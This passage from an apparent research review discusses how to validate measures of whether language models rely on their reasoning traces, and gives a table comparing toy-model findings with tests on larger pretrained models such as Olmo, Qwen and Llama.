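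A measure should therefore at least succeed on planted causes. One that fails there deserves little trust elsewhere, but one that succeeds may have done so only because the cause was strong, acted through a single route, or appeared in a trace that states each value once. Even in ordinary addition, Olmo's traces repeat carries, so they don't state each value only once. For tests on planted causes to predict how a measure will perform on natural traces, the causes would have to vary in strength and route, and some would have to leave the model able to recover.

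### Which findings carry over

The table compares the main findings from toy models with tests on larger pretrained models. "Same" means that the larger models showed the same behaviour, though the mechanism may differ.

| Shown in a toy model | Tested on a larger model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Networks fail on new combinations and lengths after narrow training | Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on the same generator by Zhao and colleagues | Same after heavy fine-tuning, which says little about natural traces |
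| Erasing a trace lowers accuracy even on tasks that don't require one | Qwen3 on the same groups, by He and colleagues | Same, but the model may never have learned to do these tasks without writing |
| Mildly damaged training traces cost little accuracy | Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on word problems, by Liang and colleagues | Same for accuracy; reliance not tested |
| Correct answers can follow invalid traces | Question answering, by Bhambri and colleagues | Same |
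| A model follows its trace on problems it can solve without one | Olmo 3 7B on addition, by Dalton | Same in ten of ten wrong traces for one checkpoint and seven of ten for another |
| Changing one written value redirects the calculation | Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiplication, by Zhu and colleagues | Mostly the same in compact traces, with exceptions where the model has a shortcut |
| Interventions can locate the parts that update the written state | Olmo 3 7B carries, by Dalton | Not reproduced with the methods tried |
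| Networks skip the written step when it is noisier than the question | None | Not tested |
| Networks recover an overwritten state from vectors at earlier positions | None | Not tested |
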